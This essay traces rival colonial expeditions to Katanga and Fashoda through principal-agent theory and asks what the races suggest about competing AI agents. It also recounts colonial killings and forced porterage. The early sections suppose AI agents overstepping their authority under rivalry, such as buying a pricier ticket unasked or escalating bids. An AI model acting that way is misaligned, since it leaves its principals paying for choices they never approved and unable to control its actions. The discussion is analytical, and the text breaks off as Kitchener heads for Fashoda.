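# Races between rival colonial agents, from Katanga to Fashoda, and what they suggest about competing AI agents

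## How rival expeditions came to race for African territory

The Scramble for Africa was the rapid division of almost the whole continent among European powers between about 1870 and 1914. Before the 1870s, Europeans mostly kept to trading towns on the coast. In the 1880s and 1890s, governments, private companies and King Leopold II of the Belgians sent expeditions into the interior to sign treaties, raise flags and build posts. In several places, two or more expeditions headed for the same territory at the same time, in what the French called a *course au clocher*, or steeplechase.

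The leaders of these expeditions acted for someone else, usually thousands of kilometres away, and had a lot of freedom to choose how. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as software, accounts or messages. It also acts for someone else with some freedom, and many AI agents now work for firms or states that compete with one another. If rivalry pushed colonial agents to act sooner, more violently or further beyond their orders, that is some reason to expect the same of AI agents. The strength of that reason depends on what the rivalry changed, and so on what the expeditions were racing for.

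### Why it mattered to be there

Fourteen states, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire, met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to agree on trade and shipping in the Congo and Niger basins and on rules for new claims. No African ruler took part. The legal scholar Craven (2015) points out in *Between law and history* that the Sultan of Zanzibar was not invited, although the main European states acknowledged his full sovereignty at the time. Swanepoel (2025) argues in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884* that the powers had already settled many boundaries and that the delegates refused to deal with partition, so the popular account of them dividing up the continent is a myth.

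The powers agreed only on narrow rules for claiming territory. Article 34 of the *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa* required a power that took new land "on the coasts of the African continent", or assumed a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Article 35 required it to establish enough authority in the coastal regions it occupied to protect existing rights and, where agreed, free trade. Lawyers came to call this standard effective occupation, meaning that a claim to territory counted only if the claimant had some real presence there. European states had already claimed most of the coast by then. British negotiators also won an exemption for protectorates, in which a state controlled a country's foreign relations without formally annexing it, so these required only notification.

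In 1885 no treaty required anyone to occupy territory inland. Diplomats extended the occupation standard inland because they found it useful against each other. Portugal claimed a belt of territory across southern Africa joining Angola to Mozambique. In the *France Portugal Treaty 1886*, the French government recognized Portugal's right to exercise its "sovereign and civilizing influence" there, without asking for any Portuguese posts. Three years later, Hansard records, a member of the British parliament asked about a press report that Portugal's foreign minister had said his country's inland rights came from the Berlin Conference.

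In a despatch of November 1889, printed in The London Gazette's *Mashonaland and Makalakaland*, Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister and foreign secretary, refused to recognize Portuguese sovereignty in territory of which Portugal "had not practically taken possession". He conceded two inland places, Tete and Zumbo, where he accepted that the Portuguese were present. His own evidence for Mashonaland, in what is now Zimbabwe, was thinner than this standard suggests. He cited no British official or post there, only an agreement of February 1888 with Lobengula, the Ndebele king, which was also his proof that Lobengula ruled Mashonaland.

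Sources differ on how much effective occupation mattered in settling colonial boundaries. Swanepoel, following the historian Katzenellenbogen, holds that it was never the determining factor in any colonial boundary in Africa and gave the partition at most some "spurious legality". Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference*, a course text, says the principle did help to settle some disputes between colonies, though powers often claimed the interior without meeting it. Portugal's quarrel with Britain fits Swanepoel's view better. By January 1890 Portugal had troops on the Shire River, in what is now Malawi, but Britain, the stronger power, made it withdraw them by threatening to break off relations. Even so, governments and their agents plainly expected presence to count in later bargaining, which is enough to explain why they raced. The Portuguese decree to which Salisbury was replying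 gave as one of its grounds the need to establish "strongholds and centres of official action" inland.

### What an expedition brought home

According to *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)* (van der Linden, 2017), European states and companies acquired African territory mainly through treaties with African rulers. Some were treaties of cession, in which a ruler handed over territory, and others were treaties of protection. Henry Morton Stanley, the explorer who worked for Leopold on the Congo, wrote that Leopold's association held treaties with more than 450 chiefs.

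Craven describes a British model treaty of protection for the Niger delta, which offered the local ruler the Queen's "gracious favour and protection". In return, the ruler promised to make no agreements with foreign powers and accepted British consular jurisdiction over British subjects. The text did not mention sovereignty, and just before the Berlin Conference a senior Foreign Office official was still asking how Britain should interpret such treaties. The German government interpreted its own, similar treaties as giving it an exclusive protectorate. Some jurists thought the treaties could not confer title because they believed African rulers had no sovereignty to give. Others thought consent was the only decent basis for a claim.

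The clause against dealing with other powers explains the hurry. If a ruler kept to it, the first expedition to get a signature shut out the second, however little the first had done on the ground. An agent who arrived a week late might find nothing left to sign. Preemption means acting earlier than one otherwise would so that a rival does not act first. Craven finds it even in the preparations for Berlin, as the prospect of a conference encouraged the powers to extend their claims as far as possible beforehand. Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon within ten days of each other in July 1884. While the delegates were meeting, Joseph Thomson was collecting treaties in northern Nigeria for a British trading company, and Carl Peters was doing the same in East Africa for a German colonial society.

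Flags and posts made a claim visible and harder to abandon. Tsar Nicholas I gave the classic statement of this when he learned that a Russian explorer had annexed the Amur basin, on the Chinese frontier, without permission: "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered."

Rival governments could also stop a race by agreeing in advance on spheres of influence, areas that each would leave to the other. Britain and Portugal did so in June 1891. King's College London quotes their promise that neither would make acquisitions or conclude treaties in the other's sphere, and adds that the negotiators knew the land only vaguely. The people who lived there had no say. Europeans had consulted them "as much as chickens are consulted about the sauce", according to a commentary from the time, republished by Black Republic of Letters as *England in Africa*.

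### Principals, agents and slow orders

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent. In this report, the principals are governments, companies, rulers or users, and the agents are the people or AI systems that act for them with some freedom to choose how.

The principals in these races included governments, chartered companies and Leopold, the king of Belgium. A chartered company was a private company that a government licensed to trade, make treaties and govern in a territory. Thomson's employer became one, the Royal Niger Company. Such a company was both an agent of the government that licensed it and the principal of the men it sent inland, so orders could go wrong between the government and the company or between the company and its men. Leopold built a private body, the Association Internationale du Congo, under cover of a programme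 of science and philanthropy, and won recognition for it from one power after another during 1884 and 1885. He then turned it into the Congo Free State, which he ruled personally rather than as king of Belgium.

The rival powers' agents were army officers, colonial officials, company employees, merchants and explorers. Historians of the British Empire, especially John Galbraith, use the term "man on the spot" for an officer or official at the frontier who made decisions before his capital could. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson builds a theory around such men. He argues that this kind of trouble arises only when the agent knows more than the principal about what is going on and the two want different things. Ministers worried about budgets, parliaments and relations with other powers, while a captain on the frontier focused on immediate threats to his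 own area and usually wanted to move faster.

Distance made both problems worse. A minister in Saint Petersburg who wrote to the Amur in 1850 had to wait five months or more for a reply. An exchange of messages between London and Burma in 1852 took about four months. The British colonial secretary Michael Hicks Beach complained of his official in southern Africa, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." Shortly afterwards, in 1879, that official started the conquest of Zululand.

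By 1890 cables had cut this to hours for places on the coast. On 11 January that year, the acting British consul in Mozambique sent a telegram marked 10.30 a.m., and The London Gazette records its arrival in London at 11.15. Mozambique's clocks were more than two and a half hours ahead of London's, so the message probably took between three and four hours.

The same correspondence also shows the limits of the telegraph. On 10 January the Portuguese foreign minister assured the British that "the most stringent orders" had gone to Mozambique the day before, and that the expedition in the Shire country had long since returned to the coast. But the British acting vice-consul had already telegraphed, on the word of the expedition's leader, that it was still there and about to fortify several stations. On the 11th the colony's official gazette announced that Portugal had resumed possession of the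 whole Shire basin. The minister may have been misinformed or bluffing, or his officers may have been ignoring him. London could not tell which, because the telegraph line stopped at the coast and the only news from inland came from people with an interest in it. An agent who did receive an order could also leave it unread. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, a French general in Algeria, advised that "one should burn instructions so as to avoid the temptation of reading them."

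Agents also had reason to expect forgiveness. A change made on the ground before the principal or the rival can object is a fait accompli, and Anderson gives three reasons why governments tended to accept one: somebody had already paid for the conquest, the public at home rallied to its countrymen, and withdrawal looked humiliating. Some agents planned on this. When Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate, sent his expedition into Mashonaland in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that the government would feel bound to rescue them. In Anderson's account, governments held back mainly because of danger, above all the danger of a crisis with another great power. So the presence of a rival may well give the man on the spot a reason to hurry and his government a reason to disown him.

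### The same terms for AI agents

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) applies principal-agent theory and the common law of agency to AI. One of his examples is Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It could order groceries, reserve tables and book flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. If a traveller asks such an agent to book a flight to Lisbon, the traveller is the principal, and the agent searches, compares fares, picks a seat and pays.

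An agent overreaches when it does more than its principal authorized or would have approved. If economy is full and the agent buys a business-class ticket without asking, it is probably overreaching, even if the traveller never forbade it. A rival, such as another buyer's agent seeking the last cheap seat, gives the agent a motive to pay first and ask afterwards. Escalation is a sequence in which each side's step prompts a stronger step from the other, as when two bidding agents keep raising their offers, or when one side protests, the other sends troops, and the first responds with an ultimatum. Agents can escalate without overreaching if their principals have told them to match whatever the other side does.

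AI agents have no direct counterpart to the slow mail, since a user can reach one in a second. Kolt still expects monitoring to be hard, because AI agents make decisions at great speed and scale that people cannot interpret. The delay that matters is the time between an agent's action and someone checking it.

### Three questions for every case

A colonial race that ended badly proves little by itself, so we ask the same three questions about each one: whether the principal authorized the act at the time, whether the rival's presence changed when the agent acted or how severely, and who suffered as a result.

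Whether an agent was authorized depends on what he had permission to do when he acted, because approval is easy to give afterward. Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, exploring for France, signed a treaty with the Makoko, a ruler on the Congo, without full powers to conclude one. The French government ratified the treaty in 1882, which made the claim French but did not mean he had been authorized to sign. It is often unclear what an agent was permitted to do, since principals gave vague orders and sometimes preferred not to know.

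The question about the rival is the hardest of the three, since it asks what would have happened without one. Colonial agents could be cruel even without a competitor. Early in 1885 the British foreign secretary received reports about Hausa labourers, British subjects from the Gold Coast, who had run away from one of the Association's stations on the Congo. By Swanepoel's account, an agent of the Association had them recaptured and ordered 100 blows each with a hippopotamus-hide whip; the ringleader died after 600. The Association also kept some of these workers at hard labour in chains. This, at least, broke its own regulations. No rival expedition appears in this account, so it is not evidence that rivalry causes violence. Killings during a race, such as that of Msiri, the ruler of Katanga, in 1891, call for the same caution, because they might have happened without a rival.

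A reckless agent usually harms his principal, who can at least dismiss him. In Africa, such agents mostly harmed third parties, who had no power to dismiss them.

The authorization question also helps distinguish dangerous races from disobedient agents. Anderson separates expansion that leaders planned and ordered from expansion that agents carried out without permission. His examples of the ordered kind include the German conquest of Poland in 1939, which started a world war but was not an agent's overreach. The French captain Marchand and the British general Kitchener, who faced each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898 with a war in prospect, had also both gone there on their governments' orders. A race that a government ordered is not overreach, however dangerous it is, because the agent did what his principal wanted. But an agent who was ordered to get there first may still overreach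 if he burns villages on the way, and each question then has to be answered separately for the burning.

If the danger is that AI agents will exceed their instructions when a rival is near, then better monitoring and more obedient models would help. But neither would stop a firm or government from telling an obedient agent to win.

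## Katanga, 1890 to 1892

Katanga, in the south-east of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was rich in copper, and Europeans hoped to find gold there too. Its strongest ruler, Msiri, was the son of a trader from present-day Tanzania and had conquered much of the region with his Yeke followers in the 1850s and 1860s. From Bunkeya, his capital, he traded ivory and slaves to caravans from Angola for muskets and gunpowder. His kingdom lay within the vaguely drawn southern border of Leopold's Congo Free State, but in 1890 Leopold had neither a treaty with Msiri nor a post on his land.

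According to Konczacki, in *William G. Stairs and the Occupation of Katanga*, some people in England argued that any foreign power could therefore rightfully occupy the country. Rhodes's chartered company, the British South Africa Company, hoped to do so. George Cawston, one of its directors, told Rhodes that he was "very keen on securing this country".

### Three envoys and no treaty

The company sent two men in 1890. Joseph Thomson, the treaty collector from northern Nigeria, reached Katanga, but mishaps on the march kept him from Bunkeya. Alfred Sharpe, a British vice-consul in what is now Malawi, set out in August from Karonga on Lake Nyasa. According to the Royal Academy for Overseas Sciences' *Sharpe (Alfred)*, Kazembe, a ruler at war with Msiri, forbade his people to sell Sharpe food or canoes. Sharpe tried to go around by the south, but turned back after all except seven of his escort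 deserted and he went a full day without eating. He then took a northern route and reached Bunkeya on 15 November by this account, or on 8 November by Konczacki's.

Msiri refused to sign anything or to fly a British flag. According to the Royal Academy, he knew that the Belgians, British and Portuguese were rivals and meant to use their rivalry. Sharpe left after about a week, having given a missionary an unsigned treaty in case Msiri changed his mind. He told his employers that the Belgians were unlikely to do better and that Katanga would be British once Msiri, who was about 60, died.

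Leopold's first expeditions started too early to be a response to Sharpe's visit. Alexandre Delcommune reached Bunkeya in October 1891 after a 15-month journey, according to AfricaMuseum's *The Yeke and the Congo Free State, from confrontation to collaboration*, so he must have started around July 1890, before Sharpe did. Paul Le Marinel left the Free State post of Lusambo on 23 December 1890, only eleven days after Sharpe got back to a British trading station near Lake Tanganyika, which was too soon for the news to have reached him. (AfricaMuseum says Leopold sent Le Marinel in 1889, which may be the date of his orders.) If these dates are right, each side was preempting a move it expected from the other but had not yet seen.

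Le Marinel arrived on 18 April 1891 with more than 300 porters and soldiers. His gunpowder store blew up the same day, causing many casualties, and he had to negotiate from a weak position until June. Msiri would not submit to the Free State or allow a post in his capital. He did allow one some 60 kilometres away on the Lofoi river, at a spot he knew was malarial and prone to flooding. Le Marinel left a lieutenant named Legat there with a handful of soldiers, and took away a letter that his colleagues read as a partial submission, though Msiri later denied that it was one. Delcommune got another refusal in October and left after a few weeks.

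By then Msiri was losing a war at home. Macola and Hogan, in *Guerrilla Warfare in Katanga*, trace the war to February 1891, when a slave belonging to a Yeke accidentally shot a woman of the Sanga, a people the Yeke had conquered. Msiri refused to hand over the slave's owner, and the Sanga, who had suffered decades of tribute and slave raids, rebelled. They burned houses in Bunkeya at night and stopped the powder caravans from Angola at the river crossings. People no longer dared work the outlying fields, the year was unusually dry, and famine followed. More than half of Bunkeya's population had fled by October or November. Msiri asked both Delcommune and the officers at Lofoi to fight the Sanga for him, without success. The kingdom might well have collapsed even if no other Europeans had come.

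### Stairs and his orders

Both sides wanted William Stairs to lead their next expedition. He was a Canadian-born officer in the British army who had recently crossed Africa with Stanley. On 18 July 1890, Cawston wrote to him in confidence to offer him a place on a British expedition to the region. Stairs declined within days. Konczacki thinks this was probably because he was still suffering from malaria.

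Early in 1891 Stairs accepted a similar offer from the Compagnie du Katanga, which investors and the Belgian state had set up to occupy Katanga for Leopold. Its founders had brought in British shareholders and directors in the hope that Britain would not press its own claim, and the British investors proposed Stairs. According to Hansard, a Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons on 7 May 1891 that Stairs had permission to serve the company. The British government was thus content to let one of its own officers compete with a company it had chartered. Konczacki says the government had no serious interest in Katanga.

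Joseph Moloney, the expedition's doctor, described Stairs's instructions in his 1893 book *With Captain Stairs to Katanga*. Stairs was to take Katanga with or without Msiri's agreement. If the British company already had a treaty with Msiri, he was to stop and wait for further orders. If he got a treaty first and a British party then appeared, he was to ask it to withdraw, and he could use force if it refused. After taking Katanga, he was to hold it until a second column arrived from the north under a Belgian captain, Lucien Bia.

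Under these orders, Stairs could use force against Msiri in any case, but whether he could use it against Europeans depended on who had signed a treaty first. The Marquis de Bonchamps, a French officer on the expedition, remarked in his published notes that African rulers often did not understand a word of what they were signing, and that the treaties mattered only to European powers in a dispute over territory.

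The expedition left the coast on 4 July with about 360 people and 200 breech-loading rifles. It had preferred the Lake Nyasa route, but Harry Johnston, the British commissioner who had sent Sharpe to Msiri the year before, warned that his campaign against slave traders made that route unsafe. The expedition marched through German East Africa instead.

### Six days in Bunkeya

Early in November, while Stairs was still on the march, Msiri decided he preferred the British after all. He had Daniel Crawford, a missionary at Bunkeya, write to Sharpe and ask for protection against the Belgians. Stairs intercepted the letter and kept it. The story comes from Crawford's memoirs and a later Belgian history, and Konczacki points out that neither Stairs nor Moloney mentioned it. If it is true, it is the clearest case in the affair of Stairs acting because he had a rival.

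On 14 November Stairs sent Msiri a letter of his own, with presents, and signed it as an Englishman. Crawford was there when it arrived and described Msiri shouting the good news to the crowd. In his official report, Stairs admitted that he had let Msiri go on believing he had come to drive out Legat, the Belgian officer at Lofoi.

Stairs reached Bunkeya on 14 December 1891. Skeletons hung on stakes around part of the town, and he wrote in his diary that no one could buy food there at any price. He first met Msiri on the 17th according to the diary, or the 16th according to the official report. Stairs reproached Msiri in public for his cruelty, Msiri blamed the local whites for spreading rumours, and the meeting ended with an offer of friendship. Msiri wanted gunpowder, but Stairs would not give him any.

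On the 19th Stairs and Msiri talked for 3 hours and 40 minutes. By Stairs's account, Msiri agreed to take the Free State's flag the next day if Stairs would first become blood brother to one of Msiri's brothers. Stairs answered that he would exchange blood with Msiri himself that day and raise the flag at once. When Msiri got up to leave, Stairs told him that the flag was going up "whether you like it or not". He then went to a nearby hill with 25 armed men and raised the flag on a pole he had taken from Msiri's enclosure.

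Msiri slipped away that night to Munema, a fortified village about two miles off. The next morning Stairs summoned him four times and then sent about 100 men under Bonchamps and Omer Bodson, a Belgian captain, to bring him back by force if necessary. Bodson went into the village with about a dozen of them, although Bonchamps begged him not to. He found Msiri in front of his house with some 300 followers, most of them carrying guns, and shot him dead.

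Accounts of the shooting conflict. Bonchamps, who was waiting outside, heard from a wounded headman that Msiri stood up and made a threatening gesture with a sabre, and that Bodson fired four times. Msiri's descendants say that he was unarmed and that Bodson shot him for refusing to come along. AfricaMuseum, which reports both versions, notes that neither Stairs nor Bonchamps saw the shooting. One of Msiri's men, probably his son Masuka, then shot Bodson, who died of the wound. Bonchamps admitted that most of his men were soon looting or firing blindly at fleeing people. The expedition cut off Msiri's head and put it on a pole. AfricaMuseum says that Stairs ordered this. Bonchamps called it barbaric but necessary, and Moloney left it out of his book.

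Sources also disagree about when the flag was raised at Bunkeya. AfricaMuseum and Konczacki both give 30 December, and Konczacki links the event to a treaty that the local chiefs signed that day. Stairs's report puts the flag on the hill on 19 December. The flag was most likely raised twice, first against Msiri's will and then with the consent of chiefs who knew he had just been killed. No source mentions a British flag being raised there.

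The company had told Stairs to take the country whether Msiri agreed or not, so the ultimatum and the first flag were within his instructions. Stairs seems to have decided on his own to give Msiri a false impression, to refuse to wait a day and to arrest him. Bodson chose to go into the village with a dozen men. The company did not disown any of it. In his report Stairs listed getting rid of Msiri among the expedition's results, and the Brussels journal that printed the report praised him for following his instructions scrupulously. That praise came afterwards, but his orders were so broad that he had little room to exceed them.

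### Whether fear of the British hurried him

The race clearly mattered to the company that sent Stairs, and it shaped his orders. It is much less clear that the race made him act faster once he was in Bunkeya.

Stairs and his officers were certainly thinking about the British. Moloney wrote that they thought Thomson would probably try again. On the march they heard that three Europeans were in Bunkeya, and for a while they believed that Thomson had arrived first, but the three were missionaries. Bonchamps recalled that some days into the talks they worried that Thomson might arrive at any moment, and he proposed kidnapping Msiri on one of his night visits to a favourite wife. Stairs refused, partly because he feared that Msiri's people would kill the missionaries in revenge. In the long meeting on the 19th, Stairs kept bringing up the British company's designs, but he did so to win Msiri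 over, so this does not show that he expected a British party that week.

Stairs wrote that he refused to wait until the next day because Msiri was stalling to call in soldiers who were away from home. That reason had nothing to do with the British. Bonchamps put the absent army at 5,000 men, which would have given an expedition with 200 rifles reason enough to hurry. Both men had an interest in making Msiri look dangerous, since they had to account for his death. But if they had wanted an excuse that would please Brussels, an approaching British column would have served at least as well.

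Hunger also made delay dangerous. Crawford had warned Stairs in writing that the capital was close to starvation. But hunger can't be the whole explanation for Stairs's haste, because he stayed for more than six weeks after the killing while two or three of his men died each day.

Sharpe, Le Marinel and Delcommune had reached the king before Stairs in the same race, and all of them accepted his refusal. Le Marinel negotiated for weeks in the spring of 1891 and left without a fight. Stairs had more modern rifles and an order to proceed without consent, and the king had already refused everybody else, so Stairs had little reason to expect that patience would work. His temperament probably mattered too. Stanley's expedition had caused a great deal of suffering, and the publisher's description of Stairs's diaries, on 49th Shelf's *History Expeditions & Discoveries*, calls him "a cruel leader"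 who condoned decapitation and mutilation.

No British agent was on his way to Katanga. Sharpe had been back at Karonga since January 1891. Thomson never set out again because the British government had quietly told him not to, as Moloney learned when he returned to London. Stairs had intercepted the one invitation that might have brought Sharpe back.

The most serious alarm came on 29 December, nine days after Msiri's death, when a rumour reached the camp that Thomson was approaching with a new expedition. Stairs was determined to resist, and Moloney was ready to join him, though he found the idea of fighting his own countrymen for a foreign king's pay "unnatural and repugnant". After an anxious week the caravan proved to belong to Arab traders. The local chiefs signed their treaty on the 30th, the day after the rumour arrived. If fear of the British sped up anything at Bunkeya, it may have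 been this treaty, though Stairs had already been negotiating with the chiefs for some time. In January, delirious with fever, Stairs imagined that Thomson had come, and he shouted for his revolver, which Moloney had taken away.

### Who paid

The two European sides never fired on each other, partly by luck. Stairs's orders allowed him to fight a British party, and he was inclined to do so. He and Moloney also knew that Rhodes's men had forced the Portuguese out of Manicaland, on the edge of Mashonaland, the year before. If London had let Thomson go, the two expeditions might have fought.

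The dead were Msiri, his son, Bodson, an unknown number of people at Munema, and many of the expedition's porters and soldiers. Stairs reported that dysentery and fever had killed at least 73 of his Zanzibaris. By Bonchamps's count, only 189 of the 400 Africans who had marched inland from Tabora, in what is now Tanzania, got back to Zanzibar. Bia's column relieved the survivors on 30 January 1892, and Stairs died of fever on the way home in June.

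Some people in Katanga gained from Msiri's fall, at least at first. Stairs made Msiri's son Mukanda Bantu chief of Bunkeya and a small area around it, and restored the Sanga chiefs' independence from the Yeke. He also claimed to have freed about 200 captives. One Sanga leader, Mulowanyama, reportedly asked Stairs to exterminate the Yeke before he left.

The Free State soon took the other side. Lieutenant Clément Brasseur took over the Lofoi post in the autumn of 1893, and according to Macola and Hogan he had a personal financial stake in the ivory he could extract. He had few soldiers, so he allied with Mukanda Bantu's Yeke, who wanted their old dominance back. In July 1894 they stormed the villages of Mutwila, a Sanga chief who had fought Msiri. They killed many women and children and carried off sixty women and fourteen tusks. In the summer of 1896 Brasseur's forces killed at least 75 people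 along two rivers in about six weeks. Brasseur died in 1897, but the campaigns continued. In 1899 his successors trapped Mulowanyama and his followers in a network of tunnels by sealing the entrances with boulders. When a Belgian officer got inside more than three months later, he counted 178 bodies.

### The settlement of 1894

Britain and the Free State settled the southern border of Katanga in an agreement of 12 May 1894, and Leopold kept Msiri's country. The border followed the watershed between the Congo and the Zambezi, the Luapula river and Lake Mweru, and then an arbitrary line to Lake Tanganyika. It left people of Kazembe's kingdom on both sides. It is hard to tell how much Stairs's treaties added, since the Free State had claimed land up to the watershed from the start. Swanepoel's doubts about whether occupation ever decided a colonial boundary may apply here.

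There was little bitterness between the rivals. A review of Moloney's book in The Spectator's *Current Literature* column in October 1893 remarked drily that the expedition had pacified Msiri with "the last and final argument of all similar disputes", then moved on to the hardships of the return journey. Moloney went exploring in the British company's territory in 1895 and 1896 (Coosemans 1948, *Moloney.Joseph Auguste*). In 1900 the body that then governed Katanga made an agreement with Robert Williams, an associate of Rhodes, that gave his company a monopoly on mineral prospecting there.

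Brasseur attacked Mutwila two months after the border agreement, and the deaths in the tunnels came five years after the agreement, when Leopold's officers no longer had a European competitor for Katanga.

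## Fashoda, 1896 to 1898

Unlike the rival expeditions to Katanga, those to Fashoda met. Fashoda was a ruined Egyptian fort on the White Nile, in what is now South Sudan. There, on 19 September 1898, a French captain with about 130 men faced a British general with about 1,500, and each claimed the place for his own side. They talked, shared a drink and left the dispute to their governments, which came close to war over it in the next six weeks.

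### Why both governments wanted the Upper Nile

Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, after anti-European riots, and promised to leave once the country had a viable government of its own. France had large investments in Egypt but stayed out of the invasion because of a cabinet crisis in Paris. It then spent years pressing Britain to name a date for leaving. Neither power held the Sudan, to the south. The Mahdists, followers of a Sudanese religious leader, had taken Khartoum from the Egyptians in 1885 and ruled much of the Sudan.

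Egypt depended on water that came through the Sudan. In January 1893 Victor Prompt, a French engineer in Egyptian service, proposed a dam on the White Nile near Fashoda. According to Grenier's *Fashoda* (1976), Prompt pointed out that the dam's owner could hold back water in a drought or release it suddenly during a flood. The idea appealed to the French president, Sadi Carnot, Prompt's former classmate, and to Théophile Delcassé, the undersecretary for colonies. Some French officials hoped that a post on the river would force Britain to negotiate about Egypt. Others wanted to join France's colonies in West Africa to French Somaliland on the east coast. In London, one member of parliament doubted that anyone could divert the Nile, but Hansard records his fear that irrigation upstream could considerably reduce the water reaching Egypt.

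The two governments had a chance to stop the race in October 1894, when a British diplomat proposed that both sides halt at the posts they already held. Field's *Fashoda Through French Eyes* traces the talks through the published French diplomatic documents. Gabriel Hanotaux, the foreign minister, seemed ready to accept. Delcassé objected that a French mission under Victor Liotard would reach the Nile before a British one coming from Uganda under Henry Colvile. Britain also insisted that France recognize an earlier Anglo-German agreement on the region. In November the French cabinet broke off the talks and told the colonial ministry to occupy the area before Colvile if it could. The race continued partly because the French thought they were winning, although Liotard never got near Fashoda.

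When rumours of a French expedition reached London, Sir Edward Grey, a junior minister at the Foreign Office, told the House of Commons on 28 March 1895 that he could not believe them. He said that if a French expedition did cross Africa under secret instructions into territory that Britain claimed, "it would be an unfriendly act, and would be so viewed by England", which was a serious threat in diplomatic language. The Spectator judged the House practically unanimous behind him. Neither country had men at Fashoda, and in the same speech Grey brushed aside a question about effective occupation, saying that much of Africa would need rearranging if powers had to meet that standard.

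The British government softened the warning within days. Lord Kimberley, the foreign secretary, told the French ambassador, Baron de Courcel, that Grey had spoken only of British claims, and hinted that the two countries might divide the Bahr el-Ghazal, the region west of the White Nile. Hanotaux suggested that a mission into disputed territory should not commit either government unless it was military. A government could use this distinction to ignore Grey's warning.

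### Who approved Marchand's mission

Jean-Baptiste Marchand was a captain in the French marine infantry who had explored and fought in West Africa under Louis Archinard. In the summer of 1895 he proposed to lead a small party from the French Congo to the Nile. He described the mission as a kind of anonymous visit by European travellers without a flag. He hoped it would lead to a European conference on the Sudan and eventually to Britain's departure from Egypt. He had read Grey's speech, and he acknowledged in his written plan that Britain would regard the mission as an unfriendly act.

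Hanotaux's government fell before it decided. The new foreign minister, the chemist Marcellin Berthelot, lost his daughter a few days after taking office and, by Grenier's account, more or less stopped doing the job. Under pressure from officials, he approved the mission on 30 November 1895, on condition that it be civilian, occupy no territory and sign no treaties.

Pierre Guieysse, the colonial minister in the same cabinet, issued the working instructions on 24 February 1896. He addressed them to Liotard, by then the chief French commissioner on the upper Ubangi river, and put Marchand under him. The mission was to reach the Nile at Fashoda, stay on good terms with the Mahdists and avoid any fighting. Guieysse also told Liotard to direct all his efforts to getting there before France's competitors. Field thinks Guieysse meant Colvile's party.

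This letter predates Britain's decision to invade the Sudan, which contradicts Hanotaux's later description of the mission as a reply to that invasion. The British cabinet decided to invade in the middle of March, after an Ethiopian army had defeated Britain's Italian allies at Adowa on the 1st. Simner, in *Face-off at Fashoda*, says that the invasion made the French hurry their preparations, which is possible, though Grenier finds no discernible effect on their plans. As in Katanga, the first side to act was trying to preempt a move it expected but had not yet seen. The French were also wrong about the direction, since they expected the British to come from Uganda in the south.

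Marchand's superiors then undermined the limits on his mission. Archinard, now a general and head of the colonial ministry's military department, told Marchand to feign compliance with the foreign ministry's conditions and to prepare to carry out his original plan once he was out of Liotard's control. Grenier takes this from the historian Roger Brown, who found it in the ministry's files. In the autumn of 1896, a former subordinate of Archinard's replaced Ernest Roume, the official who had advised scaling the mission down. In 1897 the government recalled Brazza from the Congo. He had come to regard such expeditions as adventurism. Liotard became little more than Marchand's supplier.

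Successive ministers let the mission continue. Léon Bourgeois, the prime minister, confirmed its goal to Marchand in person ten days before his cabinet fell in April 1896. Hanotaux returned to the foreign ministry and later claimed to have toned the instructions down, but Field found no trace of this in the documents. On 8 January 1898 André Lebon, the next colonial minister, sent orders that went much further than Berthelot's. Marchand was to fly the French flag, sign treaties covering all the land between the French Congo and Fashoda, and build a military post there. According to Grenier, all three broke the conditions of 1895, and the colonial ministry did not tell the foreign ministry.

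Accounts differ on whether Marchand had permission to raise the flag, probably because his orders changed along the way. Simner says he raised it against express orders. Ewans says that planting the flag at Fashoda was the mission's purpose from the start, and Cartwright, in *Fashoda Incident*, says that Marchand acted on the colonial ministry's instructions. In 1895 Marchand had proposed to travel without a flag and Berthelot had ruled out any occupation, but Lebon told him by letter to fly one. Letters from Paris took about three months to reach Marchand, so he very likely had Lebon's well before July 1898. If so, he was authorized when he acted, at least by the ministry running his mission.

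In the summer of 1898 nobody in Paris could say what the mission was for. On 4 July Georges Trouillot, another new colonial minister, wrote to Delcassé, who had just become foreign minister. He asked how to explain the mission and urged that Marchand receive precise instructions in case he met the British army. Delcassé drafted an outline on 18 July but did not send it. Trouillot wrote again in August and in September. Delcassé finally replied on 7 September, when Marchand had already been at Fashoda for two months. He wrote that the situation had changed profoundly since the mission set out, and that Marchand should preferably settle on an island near the mouth of the Sobat river instead of going on to Fashoda.

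### The journey

Marchand left Brazzaville in March 1897 with ten French officers and non-commissioned officers, a French civilian and about 150 Senegalese riflemen. They brought a 24-metre steamboat, the *Faidherbe*, which they took apart to cross the 400 kilometres of land between the Congo and Nile basins. Cartwright says that 200 enslaved porters, supplied by a local sultan, made this possible. In September 1896, a few weeks after the mission landed, a Paris newspaper had reported unrest among people living along the road up from the coast and blamed a contractor's right to requisition porters from their villages. The report, reprinted in entreprises-coloniales.fr's *Mission Marchand* (2024), describes this as a fault of the colony's whole transport system, so the mission added to an existing burden.

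The French reached Fashoda on the evening of 10 July 1898. Searight writes in *Steaming Through Africa* that they drank champagne from chipped goblets and the next morning began rebuilding the fort and planting vegetables. Two other French expeditions were supposed to join them from the east, through Ethiopia, but neither arrived. On 25 August two Mahdist steamers attacked with 1,200 to 1,500 men. Marchand's soldiers had better rifles and drove them off without losing anyone, but had only 25,000 cartridges left afterward. Marchand also signed a treaty with a chief of the Shilluk, the people of the district. The chief later told the British that he had thought Marchand was British.

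### Two officers on the river

Herbert Kitchener, a British general who commanded the Egyptian army, had spent two years advancing up the Nile and building a railway behind him. On 2 September 1898 he destroyed the main Mahdist army at Omdurman, near Khartoum. In secret orders dated 2 August, Lord Salisbury, again prime minister and foreign secretary, had told him to go to Fashoda in person after taking Khartoum. Kitchener was to avoid fighting the French and to do nothing that implied Britain recognized a French claim. Salisbury left the details of the encounter to him.

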